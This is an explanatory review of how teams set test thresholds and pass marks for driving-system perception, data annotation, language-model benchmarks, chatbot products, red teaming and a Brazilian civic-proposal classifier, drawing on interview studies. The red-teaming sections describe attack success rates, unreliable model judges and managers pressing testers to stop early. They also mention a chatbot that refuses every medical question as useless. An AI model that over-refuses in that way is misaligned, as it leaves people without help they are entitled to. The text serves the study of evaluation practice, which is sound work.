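Even perfectly labelled data can leave out important kinds of pedestrians. Six of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said that requirements for variety or completeness were missing. A function developer recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. In the other group of interviews, a participant wondered how to tell whether a dataset contained enough children and "enough variety of children".

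A threshold for the total number of images or encounters doesn't ensure that rare cases are tested enough. Suppose that only ten of the 950 encounters in the example involve a child in the dark, and the camera detects all ten. A camera that misses a quarter of such children would still have almost a 6% chance of detecting all ten. The team could therefore be confident in the camera's average detection rate for pedestrians while knowing very little about its rate for children in the dark.

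The 950 recordings also don't amount to 950 separate encounters if many show the same street or person. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined a related problem in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, using undated interviews with ten practitioners at one carmaker. Data leakage occurs when test data overlaps with training data, so the test partly measures how well the model recognises examples it was trained on. A data scientist there said that very similar data could cause leakage, as well as exact copies. Cars that collect data on the same routes produce many near-copies.

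Most of these practitioners knew about leakage, but their understanding depended on their job. Machine-learning engineers thought about how to split the data, while design and verification engineers thought about whether the data covered enough situations. Practitioners usually noticed leakage through general checks or suspicious results, and rarely through dedicated tools. Anyone relying on a figure such as 950 therefore has reason to ask how the team separated the test encounters from the training data and from each other.

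### When the threshold has to change

Sometimes a requirement can't be met with the available data. Two participants in the study by Habibullah and colleagues had received clear requirements that turned out to be unachievable. One described clients who specified how accurate the annotations had to be, then sent data that made this accuracy "basically impossible to meet". If a pedestrian appears as only a few dark pixels, even more careful annotators may be unable to tell where the legs end. The client then has to provide better data, accept lower accuracy or stop relying on such images.

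Engineers develop other requirements through testing. One participant expected to start with rough requirements and then learn through real-world tests "exactly how we want to behave". Another compared this to test-driven development, where engineers write tests first and use them to guide their work. This approach makes sense because nobody can foresee every situation on the road, and a test may reveal a hazard that the original requirement left out.

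A team risks adjusting the threshold to whatever the system can do. In the invented example, suppose that each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 150 and the team accepts this as the new limit. Even if the sensors fail independently, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian in 1 of 22,500 cases. That is one collision per 22.5 million km, more than four times the original budget, although nobody has decided to accept more collisions. Habibullah and colleagues don't report a team doing this. But their interviewees found it hard to connect the vehicle's target to the thresholds for its parts, and without that connection such a change would be easy to miss. A team can guard against this by recalculating the collision rate whenever it changes a component's limit, and by confirming the new limit on data it didn't use to choose that limit.

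Engineers didn't always want a single value. For a parking function, one participant described a range, with the car stopping within a certain distance of the vehicle behind and of the wall. Ranges allow for the system not behaving identically each time. Other participants ran large numbers of scenarios and compared the results with thresholds for safety, performance and comfort. But one participant doubted that simulation results could show that the car would do as well on the road.

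### Thresholds that lag behind the model

A threshold can also become outdated after a team has set it properly. Saeeda and Abraham conclude from their 2025 interviews that this often happens to accuracy thresholds and acceptable margins of uncertainty. They call the result requirements debt, which covers requirements that have become incomplete, inconsistent or out of date, and that cause more work the longer a team puts off correcting them. They based this conclusion on many remarks and didn't count outdated thresholds, so it doesn't show how far out of date thresholds usually are.

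In the invented example, if the carmaker replaces the camera or retrains its model, the new version may fail at the same time as the radar more often than the old one did. The camera's limit of 1 in 10,000 would then be too loose, even if the camera itself had improved. The team would have to examine the sensors together again, and perhaps repeat the 30,000 encounters. Koopman and Wagner warned in 2020 that companies probably could not afford full-scale road testing before each software update.

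An update can also improve the average while making some situations more dangerous. A machine-learning engineer interviewed in 2025 said the main requirement was that any regression be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". Suppose nine in ten encounters with pedestrians happen by day, and an update reduces the camera's misses in those encounters from 1 in 400 to 1 in 500. At night, misses rise from 1 in 130 to 1 in 80, an increase of over 60%. The overall rate barely changes and stays below the independent-sensor limit of 1 in 316.

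A solution architect in the same study described a stricter approach of calculating accuracy for every scenario and using the worst result. This would expose the problem at night if the team had defined night as a separate scenario and collected enough encounters to measure it. The two remarks come from different people and may concern different products, so they don't show that the industry has moved from one approach to the other.

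### Writing the numbers down with suppliers

Carmakers buy many components, so they often have to negotiate these thresholds with suppliers. One participant in the 2021–22 interviews said that suppliers first presented the safety assumptions they had made about their product. The carmaker then analysed the hazards for the complete vehicle and set requirements that the supplier had to meet to win the contract. The same participant, who called choosing a supplier "a leap of faith", had asked suppliers of positioning systems for a study to support their safety claims but had never received one.

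Annotation requirements were even harder to put into a contract. A supplier's employee said that carmakers were pushing for better-defined quality measures, but that his company found these very hard to define. Some carmakers preferred a long-term partner over the cheapest bidder because they could adjust the requirements with that partner.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, studied how companies handled these requirements through 19 interviews, held between September 2024 and February 2025, with people from six companies and four research organisations. Companies typically agreed the instructions with annotators and other experts, kept numbered versions and revised them in response to feedback. But one researcher at a supplier called defining requirements "mostly an ad hoc process", and a head of research said his team couldn't trace which version of the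 annotations had caused which problem. The description of typical practice may reflect what companies intend more than what they manage under pressure.

Unusual cases caused much of the difficulty. Teams were unsure, for example, whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian, and often revised the rules only after annotators had run into the problem. Money and deadlines also contributed. A quality expert reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% of the annotations to 5%. A data scientist said that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling the data properly in the first place.

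Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose a way to settle such questions in advance. The carmaker, the supplier and the annotation company fill in a "negotiation card" for each dataset, then turn it into detailed instructions. In their demonstration, a simplified emergency-braking project, the card includes these terms:

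- Annotators must find more than 99% of road users, and missed ones are grounds for rejecting a batch.
- At least 95% of decisions to label someone a pedestrian rather than a rider must be correct.
- At least 5% of the road users must be children, 10% wheelchair users and 15% e-scooter riders.
- At least 5% of road users must be more than half hidden.
- The supplier's quality team checks 10% of the delivered images every week.

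The instructions also settle disputed cases and give the reasons. If a pedestrian's legs are hidden, annotators must draw a box around the whole estimated body, because the software needs the position of the feet to predict where the person will walk. They must ignore reflections in shop windows, which could make the car brake when nobody is there. Each rule has an acceptance criterion and a reference to the part of the card it serves.

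The quotas give annotators and data collectors definite targets, which the people interviewed by Heyn and colleagues lacked. But Peng and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration and don't derive them from a collision rate, so a real team would still have to explain why 5% of children is enough.

It would also have to check that its audit could enforce the threshold. The card specifies weekly batches of 1,000 images, so the quality team would examine 100. If annotators had missed someone in 2% of the images, a random sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of containing none of those errors. If the team checked half as many images, as the quality expert's company had done, that chance would rise to 36%.

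Peng and colleagues compared their own method with a list of 18 common annotation errors and judged that it addressed at least one cause of each. They reported positive informal feedback from partners in the car industry but had not yet tried the method on a working annotation project.

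## How tests and pass marks are chosen for language models

A team that builds a chatbot has to choose both the test and the pass mark with much less information than engineers who work on driving systems. Those engineers can at least start from a tolerable number of collisions. The chatbot team usually has no such figure, and it can't list in advance everything people will type.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three decisions that teams often conflate. A team decides what to assess, such as helpfulness. It then chooses a way to measure it, such as users' ratings, and sets an acceptance criterion, such as an average of at least four out of five. A team can make the first two decisions sensibly and still not know what score is good enough.

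### What benchmark scores decide

Benchmarks are well suited to comparing models because every model gets the same prompts. The 19 people Hardy and colleagues interviewed in September 2024 mainly used them for this. If a new version scored worse than the old one, developers looked for the mistake or undid the change. One research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. Good scores had less influence. The researchers labelled 18 interview passages as being about comparing two models, but only three as being about using a benchmark to decide whether to deploy one. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark score, good or bad.

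In academic research, the pass mark was often the previous best score. One team lead said a paper wouldn't get published if its method didn't beat the benchmark. This pass mark is public and precise, but a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

People who release products or advise governments need to know whether a model is safe enough, and a ranking can't show that. One AI engineer gave the example of several models that score between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark. A law firm might want to wait for a model that scores 95% or 99%. But if people score only 60% on the same questions, the models are already doing very well.

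A research scientist who built safety tests for his company couldn't use public benchmarks because the company's own policy defined what was safe. He rarely reported a single number, since improving one result often made another worse. A chatbot that refused every medical question would never give dangerous medical advice, but it would be useless to patients. His developers wanted one number to optimise, but he resisted because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. He became nervous when colleagues called a model ready to launch based on a benchmark result, because nobody could know how people would use the model.

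Li and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Although they built benchmarks themselves, those working in industry didn't use published ones for their own companies' safety decisions. They relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, and kept changing their tests. One developer said it was unclear what should follow from a bad score. Another had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone had adopted it. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that published prompts would soon end up in training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The study is too small to show how common any of this is.

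There is still a good case for public benchmarks. An academic told Hardy and colleagues that with a benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". A company can fit an internal test closely to its product, but it can also choose an easy test, or change the test after a bad result, without outsiders finding out. A developer interviewed by Li and colleagues thought safety benchmarks could be used to hold companies accountable because the benchmarks are independent of the model's development. She also suggested using them to make government rules testable.

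Public benchmark questions can leak into training data, so an engineer in the 2024 interviews kept his company's test data private. An independent body could reduce this problem by keeping the questions secret and publishing the scores, which would give companies comparable results without letting them train on the answers.

The developer of a public benchmark sets the questions and the scoring rule, but whoever uses the score decides how high it must be. The product staff in these studies based that decision on the previous version, company policy and other tests. Some frontier developers publish their own pass marks, but no participant quoted in either study gave a written score that a model had to reach before release.

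### When raters disagree about harm

A benchmark score also depends on the people who judge which answers are harmful. The developer who told Li and colleagues that psychiatrists struggle to agree on harm treated the disagreement as a fault. To correct it, he trained his expert raters in groups and had them label the material in several rounds. Another developer saw low agreement as a finding. She pointed out that people in different parts of the world worry about different stereotypes, and she wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views.

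An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Two psychiatrists read the same 100 chatbot replies and each mark ten as harmful, but only four replies appear on both lists.

| | Second psychiatrist: harmful | Second psychiatrist: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist: harmful | 4 | 6 |
| First psychiatrist: safe | 6 | 84 |

If two raters each mark ten of the same 100 replies at random, they will agree on about 82 of them, because most replies will be marked by neither. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most agreement above chance that was possible. If the raters agree on 88 replies, kappa is (88 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports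 a kappa of 0.76 for the two researchers who labelled its interviews, and describes this as substantial agreement.

Suppose the pass mark allows at most 5% harmful replies. Whether the chatbot passes then depends on how the team treats the 12 disputed replies.

| Rule for disputed replies | Harmful replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count a reply if either psychiatrist marked it | 16 of 100 (16%) | Fail |
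| Count a reply only if both marked it | 4 of 100 (4%) | Pass |
| Leave out disputed replies | 4 of 88 (4.5%) | Pass |

A team that writes down "at most 5%" also has to write down the rule for disputed replies. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Yu and colleagues of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which came with some disclosure of uncertain labels. Developers often dealt with the uncertainty by requiring a minimum level of agreement, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases on which a product team may most need guidance.

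When psychiatrists label the same replies differently, a team can get some indication of why by asking each of them to label the replies again a month later. If they contradict their own earlier labels, the instructions are probably unclear or the raters careless. If they repeat their earlier labels and still disagree with each other, they probably have different standards, and somebody has to decide whose standard applies. Group training can hide such a difference if the less senior rater gives in.

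### Why product teams struggle to act on results

Teams that build on somebody else's model have to test the whole product, including the instructions they give the model and any documents it searches. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 who mostly did this kind of work, in organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies. Seventeen of them had trouble turning test results into improvements.

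One participant's team built a product that answered questions from customers' documents. In a meeting about how to evaluate it, she realised that designers, product managers and engineers were talking about different things. They eventually settled on groundedness, meaning whether the documents support the answer, because it was the measure they "were rejecting the least". However, they had no acceptance criterion for it. When she asked what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would monitor trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied.

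Even a team that wants to act may not know what to change. An unsupported answer can result from poor instructions, a search that finds the wrong documents, or the model itself. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are unsupported. The team could repeat the questions and give the model the right documents by hand. If only 12 answers were then unsupported, the search would be the main problem. Van der Maden's team recommends this kind of testing, in which developers change one thing at a time.

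Small changes are hard to detect. If a product gives supported answers half the time on average, its score on 100 fresh questions will fall from 40 to 60 in about 96% of tests, so a rise from 50 to 55 after a change to the instructions could easily be luck.

Comments from users can be just as hard to act on. One team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this and accepted that they had to act, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to shorten the replies, change the tone or redesign the conversation. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give even less detail. A participant who worked on legal research said they were of little use because a legal answer can go wrong in several specific ways.

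One data scientist took a more systematic approach, using STPA, the hazard analysis that responsible-AI staff had found promising but daunting in 2022. His team listed what must not happen, turned the list into requirements and linked every test to one of them, so they knew which requirement the product had broken when a test failed. His account is stronger evidence than the first impressions from 2022 because he had used the method at work, but it is one person's experience.

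The same data scientist said that finding a problem near the launch date often changed nothing. If evaluators had no solution, the team released the product and promised to deal with the problem later. He said that nobody would ever invest in fixing some of these problems.

### How product teams decide that a version is good enough

Twelve of the 19 practitioners started with what they called vibe checks, trying out the product to see whether the answers felt right. Some made these checks more systematic. For example, a designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet, though she still described her method as based on vibes. Fifteen practitioners also worked with experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers.

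Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such judgements are a reasonable response to systems that can give many acceptable answers to one question, and that the team has to renegotiate what counts as success for each project. This is persuasive for a fictional character's voice, but less so for software that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into a clinical report, where one participant said that a single wrong word could negate the whole document. Experts can count such errors, and a team can set a limit for them.

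Teams that do use a number may choose it because it's easy to explain. A data scientist working on content moderation picked the F1 score to give colleagues a single figure. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the filter flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A filter with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but the first misses four in ten harmful posts and the second misses one in ten. A pass mark of 0.7 would accept both, so a team worried about harm needs a separate limit on misses.

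Wang and colleagues examined how companies balance such qualities. They interviewed 15 practitioners from different companies and then surveyed 50 others. The interviews are undated, and most participants worked on systems such as fraud detection or product recommendations, so the results apply only indirectly to language models. For products that must respond immediately, speed and cost often came first, and accuracy only had to be acceptable. One participant said that more than 30% of users gave up if a search took longer than a second. Survey respondents rated their agreement with the researchers' statement of this trade-off at an average of 4.16 out of 5, which shows that they recognised the trade-off but not how much accuracy they gave up.

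Some of these practitioners had exact numbers for other decisions. One retrained a detector of fake documents after finding 50 new high-quality fakes, and another retrained a model after collecting 100 new web pages. But a senior data scientist said only that a fast, cheap model needed "acceptable accuracy".

Some teams tested a new version by releasing it to fewer than 5% of users. They withdrew it if business results were poor and otherwise extended it to everyone. This acceptance criterion is clear, but it is a weak test of safety. If a product had 100,000 users and the new version would seriously harm one in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 users would have a 61% chance of harming nobody. Even if the trial did harm someone, business results would hardly change.

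Business results may also fail to reveal unfairness. Ten of the 15 interviewees rated fairness as unimportant or only slightly important in their work. Interviewees in regulated fields were more concerned. One who worked on financial risk said the company would face legal action if women received lower credit scores than men with similar financial histories.

The pass mark for a product therefore usually comes from the team that builds it, together with managers and sometimes clients or outside experts. They base it on judgement, business results and whatever measure they can agree on. Many leave little record of how they chose it. Only six of the 19 practitioners interviewed in 2025 described documenting their evaluation methods. One had made cards that defined each measure, and also wanted to record why the team had chosen it. Large companies have the problem too. In an earlier study at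 Microsoft, which van der Maden's team summarises without giving its interview dates, 46.5% reported choosing their measures ad hoc.

### How red teamers choose their targets

Red teamers have to decide which failures to look for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or use collections of red-teaming prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The interviews are undated, but one participant said the field had existed for about a year and a half, since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, which suggests he was speaking in 2024.

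Ten participants reused existing collections and usually adopted their definitions of harm, but one removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with the labels. Participants who made their own selection relied heavily on personal judgement. One focused on illegal activities because he thought them more serious than false news about celebrities. Another, who was testing for social stigmas, consulted people and published papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

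Some participants fixed their risk categories in advance. One started with 22 categories, while another instead collected real conversations and then sorted them into six types of risk. Fixed categories make it easier to compare models, but testers may overlook a harm that isn't on the list. Experts from outside computer science could help, but none of the 22 participants had worked with any on red teaming. One participant said that only professionals could judge whether some dangerous instructions were accurate.

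In companies, someone other than the tester often chooses the target. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, but the paper does not date the interviews. Some interviewees received their targets from managers or clients. A risk-management expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and internet-monitoring firms had compiled. At a social media company, each of four team members was responsible for different keywords, and the team discussed only the words on its list.

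A keyword list makes results easy to check, because the chatbot either produces a banned word or doesn't. China also has formal standards with numerical pass marks. A chatbot can still give harmful advice without using any banned word, and a team that looks only for those words will miss it. Few of the red teamers used research on users to find such gaps. When interviewers asked whom they were protecting, the red teamers gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to the customers of one shopping site.

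### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded

Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Deciding which answers count as harmful is difficult because a model may refuse at first and then provide harmful information in the same reply, or give instructions that sound dangerous but wouldn't work. Eight of the 22 participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used some human evaluation, but people can't practically evaluate every answer in a large test. One organiser of red-teaming competitions, for example, had collected more than two million conversations in a single event.

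Many researchers use another language model or a classifier to judge a model's answers. One participant found that such a judge could give different scores to the same prompt, and warned that this made thresholds hard to enforce. Even a consistent judge can distort the result. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 produce a harmful answer. The judge catches 18 of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the 980 harmless answers, or about 20. The reported rate of harmful answers is then 3.8%, although the true rate is 2%. If the maximum allowed were 3%, the model would fail because of the judge's errors. With a more lenient judge, the same model could pass.

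The team can guard against this by choosing the judge before the test and having people check its decisions. In this example, they would need to read the 38 flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. One participant combined checks in a similar way, using a machine first, then fixed rules, then human readers.

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate wouldn't measure everyday risk. A carmaker that saw no failures in 3,000 typical encounters could conclude that failures are rarer than one in 1,000. A red team can't conclude this from 3,000 attempts without a harmful answer, because it chooses its prompts deliberately rather than sampling at random from what people type. A determined attacker may also keep trying until something works. Of the 22 participants, 19 studied only single questions and answers, so their results may not hold for longer conversations. Attack success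 rates are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts with the same judge.

### When red teaming stops and what happens to the findings

Red teaming has no natural end because there is always another prompt to try. The researchers wanted to cover as many kinds of failure as possible, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues don't report a rule for deciding when the researchers had covered enough. The competition organiser said no collection could ever be called representative, since new risks kept appearing. Cost limited some projects. One laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its red teaming involved harmful content, which broke the terms of use.

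In companies, the launch date and management often determine how models are tested and what counts as a pass. Eleven of the participants interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it took place just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean an expensive redesign. One red teamer said that by the fifth day of testing, his boss was hinting that they should let the system's defenders, known as the blue team, win.

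Another participant's red team found a flaw in the basic design of a weather-prediction system, and the defenders could not fix it. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. If the company later counted only the problems the team had found before that order, the system would look safer than it was. Comparing that count with the count for a system whose testers had been free to continue would also be misleading.

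Resistance can affect the result before testing starts by influencing the choice of staff. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. More than half the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and some struggled with the work. Most companies gave no formal psychological support to people who had to look at disturbing material. At one company, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and women gradually replaced them. A team that keeps losing people is also likely to lose its knowledge of earlier failures.

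Close contact with developers can also narrow the search for faults. One participant said that red teamers who knew how colleagues had trained a model tended to look where the developers expected problems. Another team's manager told its members to avoid methods already documented online because the engineers would have fixed those problems. Skipping those methods may save time, but the team then relies on fixes it hasn't checked.

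Some findings lead to changes. One red teamer wrote reports on the problems he found and sent suggestions to the relevant departments. In a project on AI for psychological therapy, the team arranged for a counsellor to contact test users who showed signs of distress. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said its early results fell short of Apple's standards for release on the App Store. Apple set this pass mark, so the developers couldn't negotiate it with their own red team. But the tests she described included heavy traffic and poor network connections, so her example is more relevant to reliability than to harmful content.

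An engineer at an online retailer described a much weaker pass mark. Her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, because it expected regulators to go after the worst offender. A company that follows this rule can lower its standard whenever its competitors lower theirs.

The red teamers in China could point to written keyword lists and, in one case, an app store's release standards. The pressure to stop testing, though, often came as hints or what one participant called "subtle directives". An auditor with only the documents could therefore see what a team had tested but not why it stopped. These are the red teamers' accounts, and their managers might say they reacted reasonably to expensive demands made just before a launch. A dated log of every attempt and unresolved finding, naming the person who ended the test, would help an auditor judge between the two versions.

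## How a model is accepted when no threshold was written down

Interviewees' accounts of how a team judged its results are easier to check if researchers can also read the team's records. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* uses both interviews and records to study a text classifier for Brazil's national participation platform. Citizens have submitted more than 60,000 proposals to the platform since 2023, far more than officials can read one by one. The team wanted the classifier to sort them by theme, so that government managers could summarise and answer them and the platform could recommend proposals to citizens.

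The classifier wasn't safety-critical. If it files a rural housing proposal under agriculture, the proposal may end up in the wrong report, but nobody is injured. The case is useful because the researchers followed one project for 15 months, from January 2025 to March 2026, and found no agreement on how accurate the classifier had to be.

### Rebuilding the history from documents

The researchers began with the project's 43 documents: 10 task descriptions, 15 records of code changes, six programming notebooks, five presentations and seven sets of meeting notes. The lead author listed every requirement and every criterion for judging the system, then merged those that meant the same thing, which left 95 items. An item counted as formalised if a task description or meeting note stated it explicitly, even in a single line. Only 38 items (40%) met this standard.

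| What the items cover | Items | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must do | 21 | 13 |
| Other qualities the system must have | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept an output or a piece of work | 23 | 13 |
| How to assess the system | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

More than half of the acceptance criteria were written down, but they did little to show whether the classifier was useful. Most were technical measures or checks that the software worked, and only one recorded a judgement by someone who knew the subject.

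The 40% is a rough figure because one person decided what counted as a separate item. It may also be too high, because 14 more requirements and seven more criteria came up later, in the interviews, and including them lowers the share to 38 of 116, or 33%.

The lead author interviewed six people between 21 August and 18 September 2026: two software engineers, a data engineer, a leader of the machine-learning work and two political scientists, one of whom had directed the government body that requested the platform. After some open questions, the interviewer showed each of them three to five episodes from the reconstructed history and asked them to confirm, complete or correct each one. Agreeing with a leading question didn't count as confirmation, so participants had to add something of their own. Of the 13 episodes in the final history, the interviews strongly supported three, partly supported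 three, weakly supported four and didn't cover the other three well enough to assess them. About half of the history therefore rests mainly on the documents.

Medical researchers use a similar method, called chart-stimulated recall, in which doctors explain their decisions with the patient's notes in front of them. *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* (Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley, 2017) examined eight such studies. The notes prompted doctors to give reasons they had never recorded, and showed where what they had done differed from what they said they usually did. For example, some obstacles that doctors had described in general terms didn't appear in their cases, while others, such as forgetting, came up only when they discussed a particular patient.

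The notes didn't stop doctors from inventing plausible reasons afterwards, or from remembering things they hadn't done. In one study, researchers dropped several cases from the previous two weeks because the doctors couldn't recall whether they had discussed screening. The Brazilian interviews took place five to 20 months after the events. People may remember a long project better than one consultation, but a dated record that they made a choice is more reliable than their explanation of why.

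### How the classifier got its categories

The most important requirement was the list of categories, but no requirement specified one when the work began. Without a list, nobody could label proposals, train a classifier or say whether its answers were right.

The team started with topic modelling, which groups texts that use similar language and needs no list of categories. Managers would then have had to work out what each group meant, which one engineer thought would be a heavy mental burden. The project's coordinator said that a draft list of categories also passed between the government body, the team and the moderators, and seemed nearly finished when someone rejected it as "not at all what I want".

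The solution was the Controlled Vocabulary of Electronic Government, known by its Portuguese initials, VCGE. *Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals* (Ferreira, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an official list of 26 broad themes, such as energy, housing and sanitation, each with narrower terms. The former director said their office had suggested it, and the other political scientist also claimed the idea. The former director called it only "the best parameterized one available at that moment", while the other political scientist valued being able to explain where the themes came from. An engineer pointed out that managers already knew the terms. The study's conclusion that the VCGE was chosen for its legitimacy therefore combines several motives, including the fact that it already existed.

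At first, the VCGE only guided the topic model. The team gave its terms double weight, and the match between the model's groups and the official themes rose from 0.21 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Later, the team trained a classifier on labelled examples to assign the categories directly, so the vocabulary now defined which answers were right. The leader of the machine-learning work said an advantage of this approach was that the team could now calculate scores against reference labels.

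The former director complained that the definition was "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen" and that almost every proposal involved several policies. An engineer said a proposal could belong to three or four categories, but the team had limited the output to two for simplicity. No interviewee reported checking the categories with citizens.

The rejected list resembles what *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. Developers who graded a language model's outputs kept revising their criteria as they read, and one participant said people "know a bad output when they see it". A team may therefore have to look at real outputs before it can write a sensible requirement. It can still settle the requirement afterwards and test the system on outputs nobody has seen.

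### Why the available scores didn't settle the matter

The team had plenty of scores. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same classifier, reports them and also draws on three interviews from October 2025. The two studies share a lead author, so they aren't independent. In a test on 2,000 proposals, the best version matched the reference label 67% of the time. Its average F1 score across the categories was only 0.51, which suggests that it did worse on the rarer ones.

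Whether 67% accuracy is good depends on what it is compared with. The largest category made up 20% of the training examples, so a program that always chose it would be right about a fifth of the time. The classifier did more than three times as well, but a manager might still find one error in three unacceptable.

The reference labels were also unreliable, because a language model had produced them. When three experts labelled 200 of the proposals, at least two of them agreed on 159, and the model's label matched theirs on only half of those. If half of all the reference labels were wrong, a classifier that matched them 67% of the time could be right anywhere from 17% to 83% of the time, depending on whether it mostly copied the wrong labels or corrected them. More human labelling wouldn't have removed the problem entirely. Two experts agreed closely (kappa 0.81), but the third agreed much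 less with either of them (0.34 and 0.32), so someone would have had to decide whose labels to use.

Even a written threshold could have misled the team. One version used separate models for common and rare categories, which scored 77% and 75%, the best results of all, when the team tested each on its own categories. When the team tested the two models together, as they would run in service, accuracy fell to 53%, the worst result, because the first model was too confident and kept proposals that it should have passed to the second. This version would have passed a 70% threshold on the separate tests.

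### What the interviews revealed about acceptance

One political scientist interviewed for *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* had expected the classifier to be right most of the time, but admitted that the team had never settled how often. An engineer said people couldn't tell from the F1 score what the result meant. Subject experts instead read examples and checked whether each proposal belonged to its theme. After one such review, they judged the classification "still very far off", so the team had a reason to revise it but still had no target.

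The coordinator also described a political assessment of whether the system was "mature enough" to go into production without damaging the platform's credibility. None of the criteria in the 43 documents included such a condition, so a researcher who had read only the documents would have missed it.

Nobody had set a rule for combining the scores, the experts' judgement and the political assessment. A poor result on any of them could delay the work, but a good score wasn't enough to show that the classifier was ready. One interviewee said the electoral calendar had blocked deployment of something the team considered ready, although nobody had measured its readiness. The researchers found no evidence that the classifier went into production or that anyone tested whether it helped managers or citizens. The team had decided the classifier was worth more work, which is a much weaker decision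 than accepting it for use.

Expectations could still surface during the interviews. When the former director saw a table of results, he or she first asked, "But do they only accept one tag?" The director said people had discussed multiple labels before. The table therefore probably revived an old expectation, though the interviewer may have influenced the reaction. The lead author had worked on the AI team since January 2025, so participants may have softened their criticism in front of a colleague.

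The interviewees didn't discuss in any depth whether the classifier made more mistakes with some groups' proposals than with others'. The interview guide had no question specifically about discrimination, so the omission isn't evidence that the team ignored it. The researchers also didn't interview citizens or ministry managers, who might have had different ideas of an acceptable result.

Similar political concerns appear outside Brazil. Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (*Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, 2024) interviewed seven politicians and 13 public servants in Chile and Uruguay about language tools for analysing citizens' comments. The interviews are undated. Politicians wanted tools that would show voters that the process was fair, while public servants cared more about their superiors' approval. Neither group could clearly say who should deal with the consequences of careless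 adoption. The interviews were about using such tools in general, so they support the finding that legitimacy matters, but not that it outweighs accuracy when someone accepts a particular model.

### Turning a score into a criterion

Explaining scores was already difficult before today's language models. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) reports undated interviews with four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, about how they worked out what customers needed. One of them said that customers "don't understand the performance measures".

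Another interviewee, a data scientist, recommended measuring recall instead of accuracy. In the data scientist's example, 10% of the records in a dataset contain errors, so a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate but useless. Its recall would be zero because it finds none of the errors.

The interviewee who complained about customers preferred lift, which measures how much better a model does than random selection. Suppose a company wants to find women aged 20 to 40, who make up 15% of the population. If 60% of the people the model picks belong to that group, its lift is 60 / 15, or 4. Customers may find "four times better than chance" easier to understand than "60% precision". But a model that looks for a disease affecting 1% of people would also have a lift of 4 if 4% of the people it flagged had the disease. Like F1, lift can hide how many cases the model misses.

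Vogelsang and Borg concluded that requirements engineers should translate between customers and data scientists. Their four interviews were too few to show how common the problem was, but the 2025 interviews by van der Maden and colleagues included a product team in a similar position, with a groundedness score but no acceptance criterion. In Brazil, a better explanation of F1 might have helped people discuss the classifier, but someone would still have had to decide how many wrong categories were tolerable.

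That decision involves values as well as statistics. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that detects skin cancer. The software should perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but a lower standard may be enough if it only adds to visits to a general practitioner. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify that level.

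The Brazilian study recommends agreeing early on a sample of results for experts to review, an explicit threshold, and a plan for evaluating the system in use. For example, managers could agree to accept the classifier if experts found no more than ten wrong categories in 100 new proposals. The managers would understand this threshold without knowing what F1 means, and they could argue about whether ten was too many.

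### What may carry over to safety decisions

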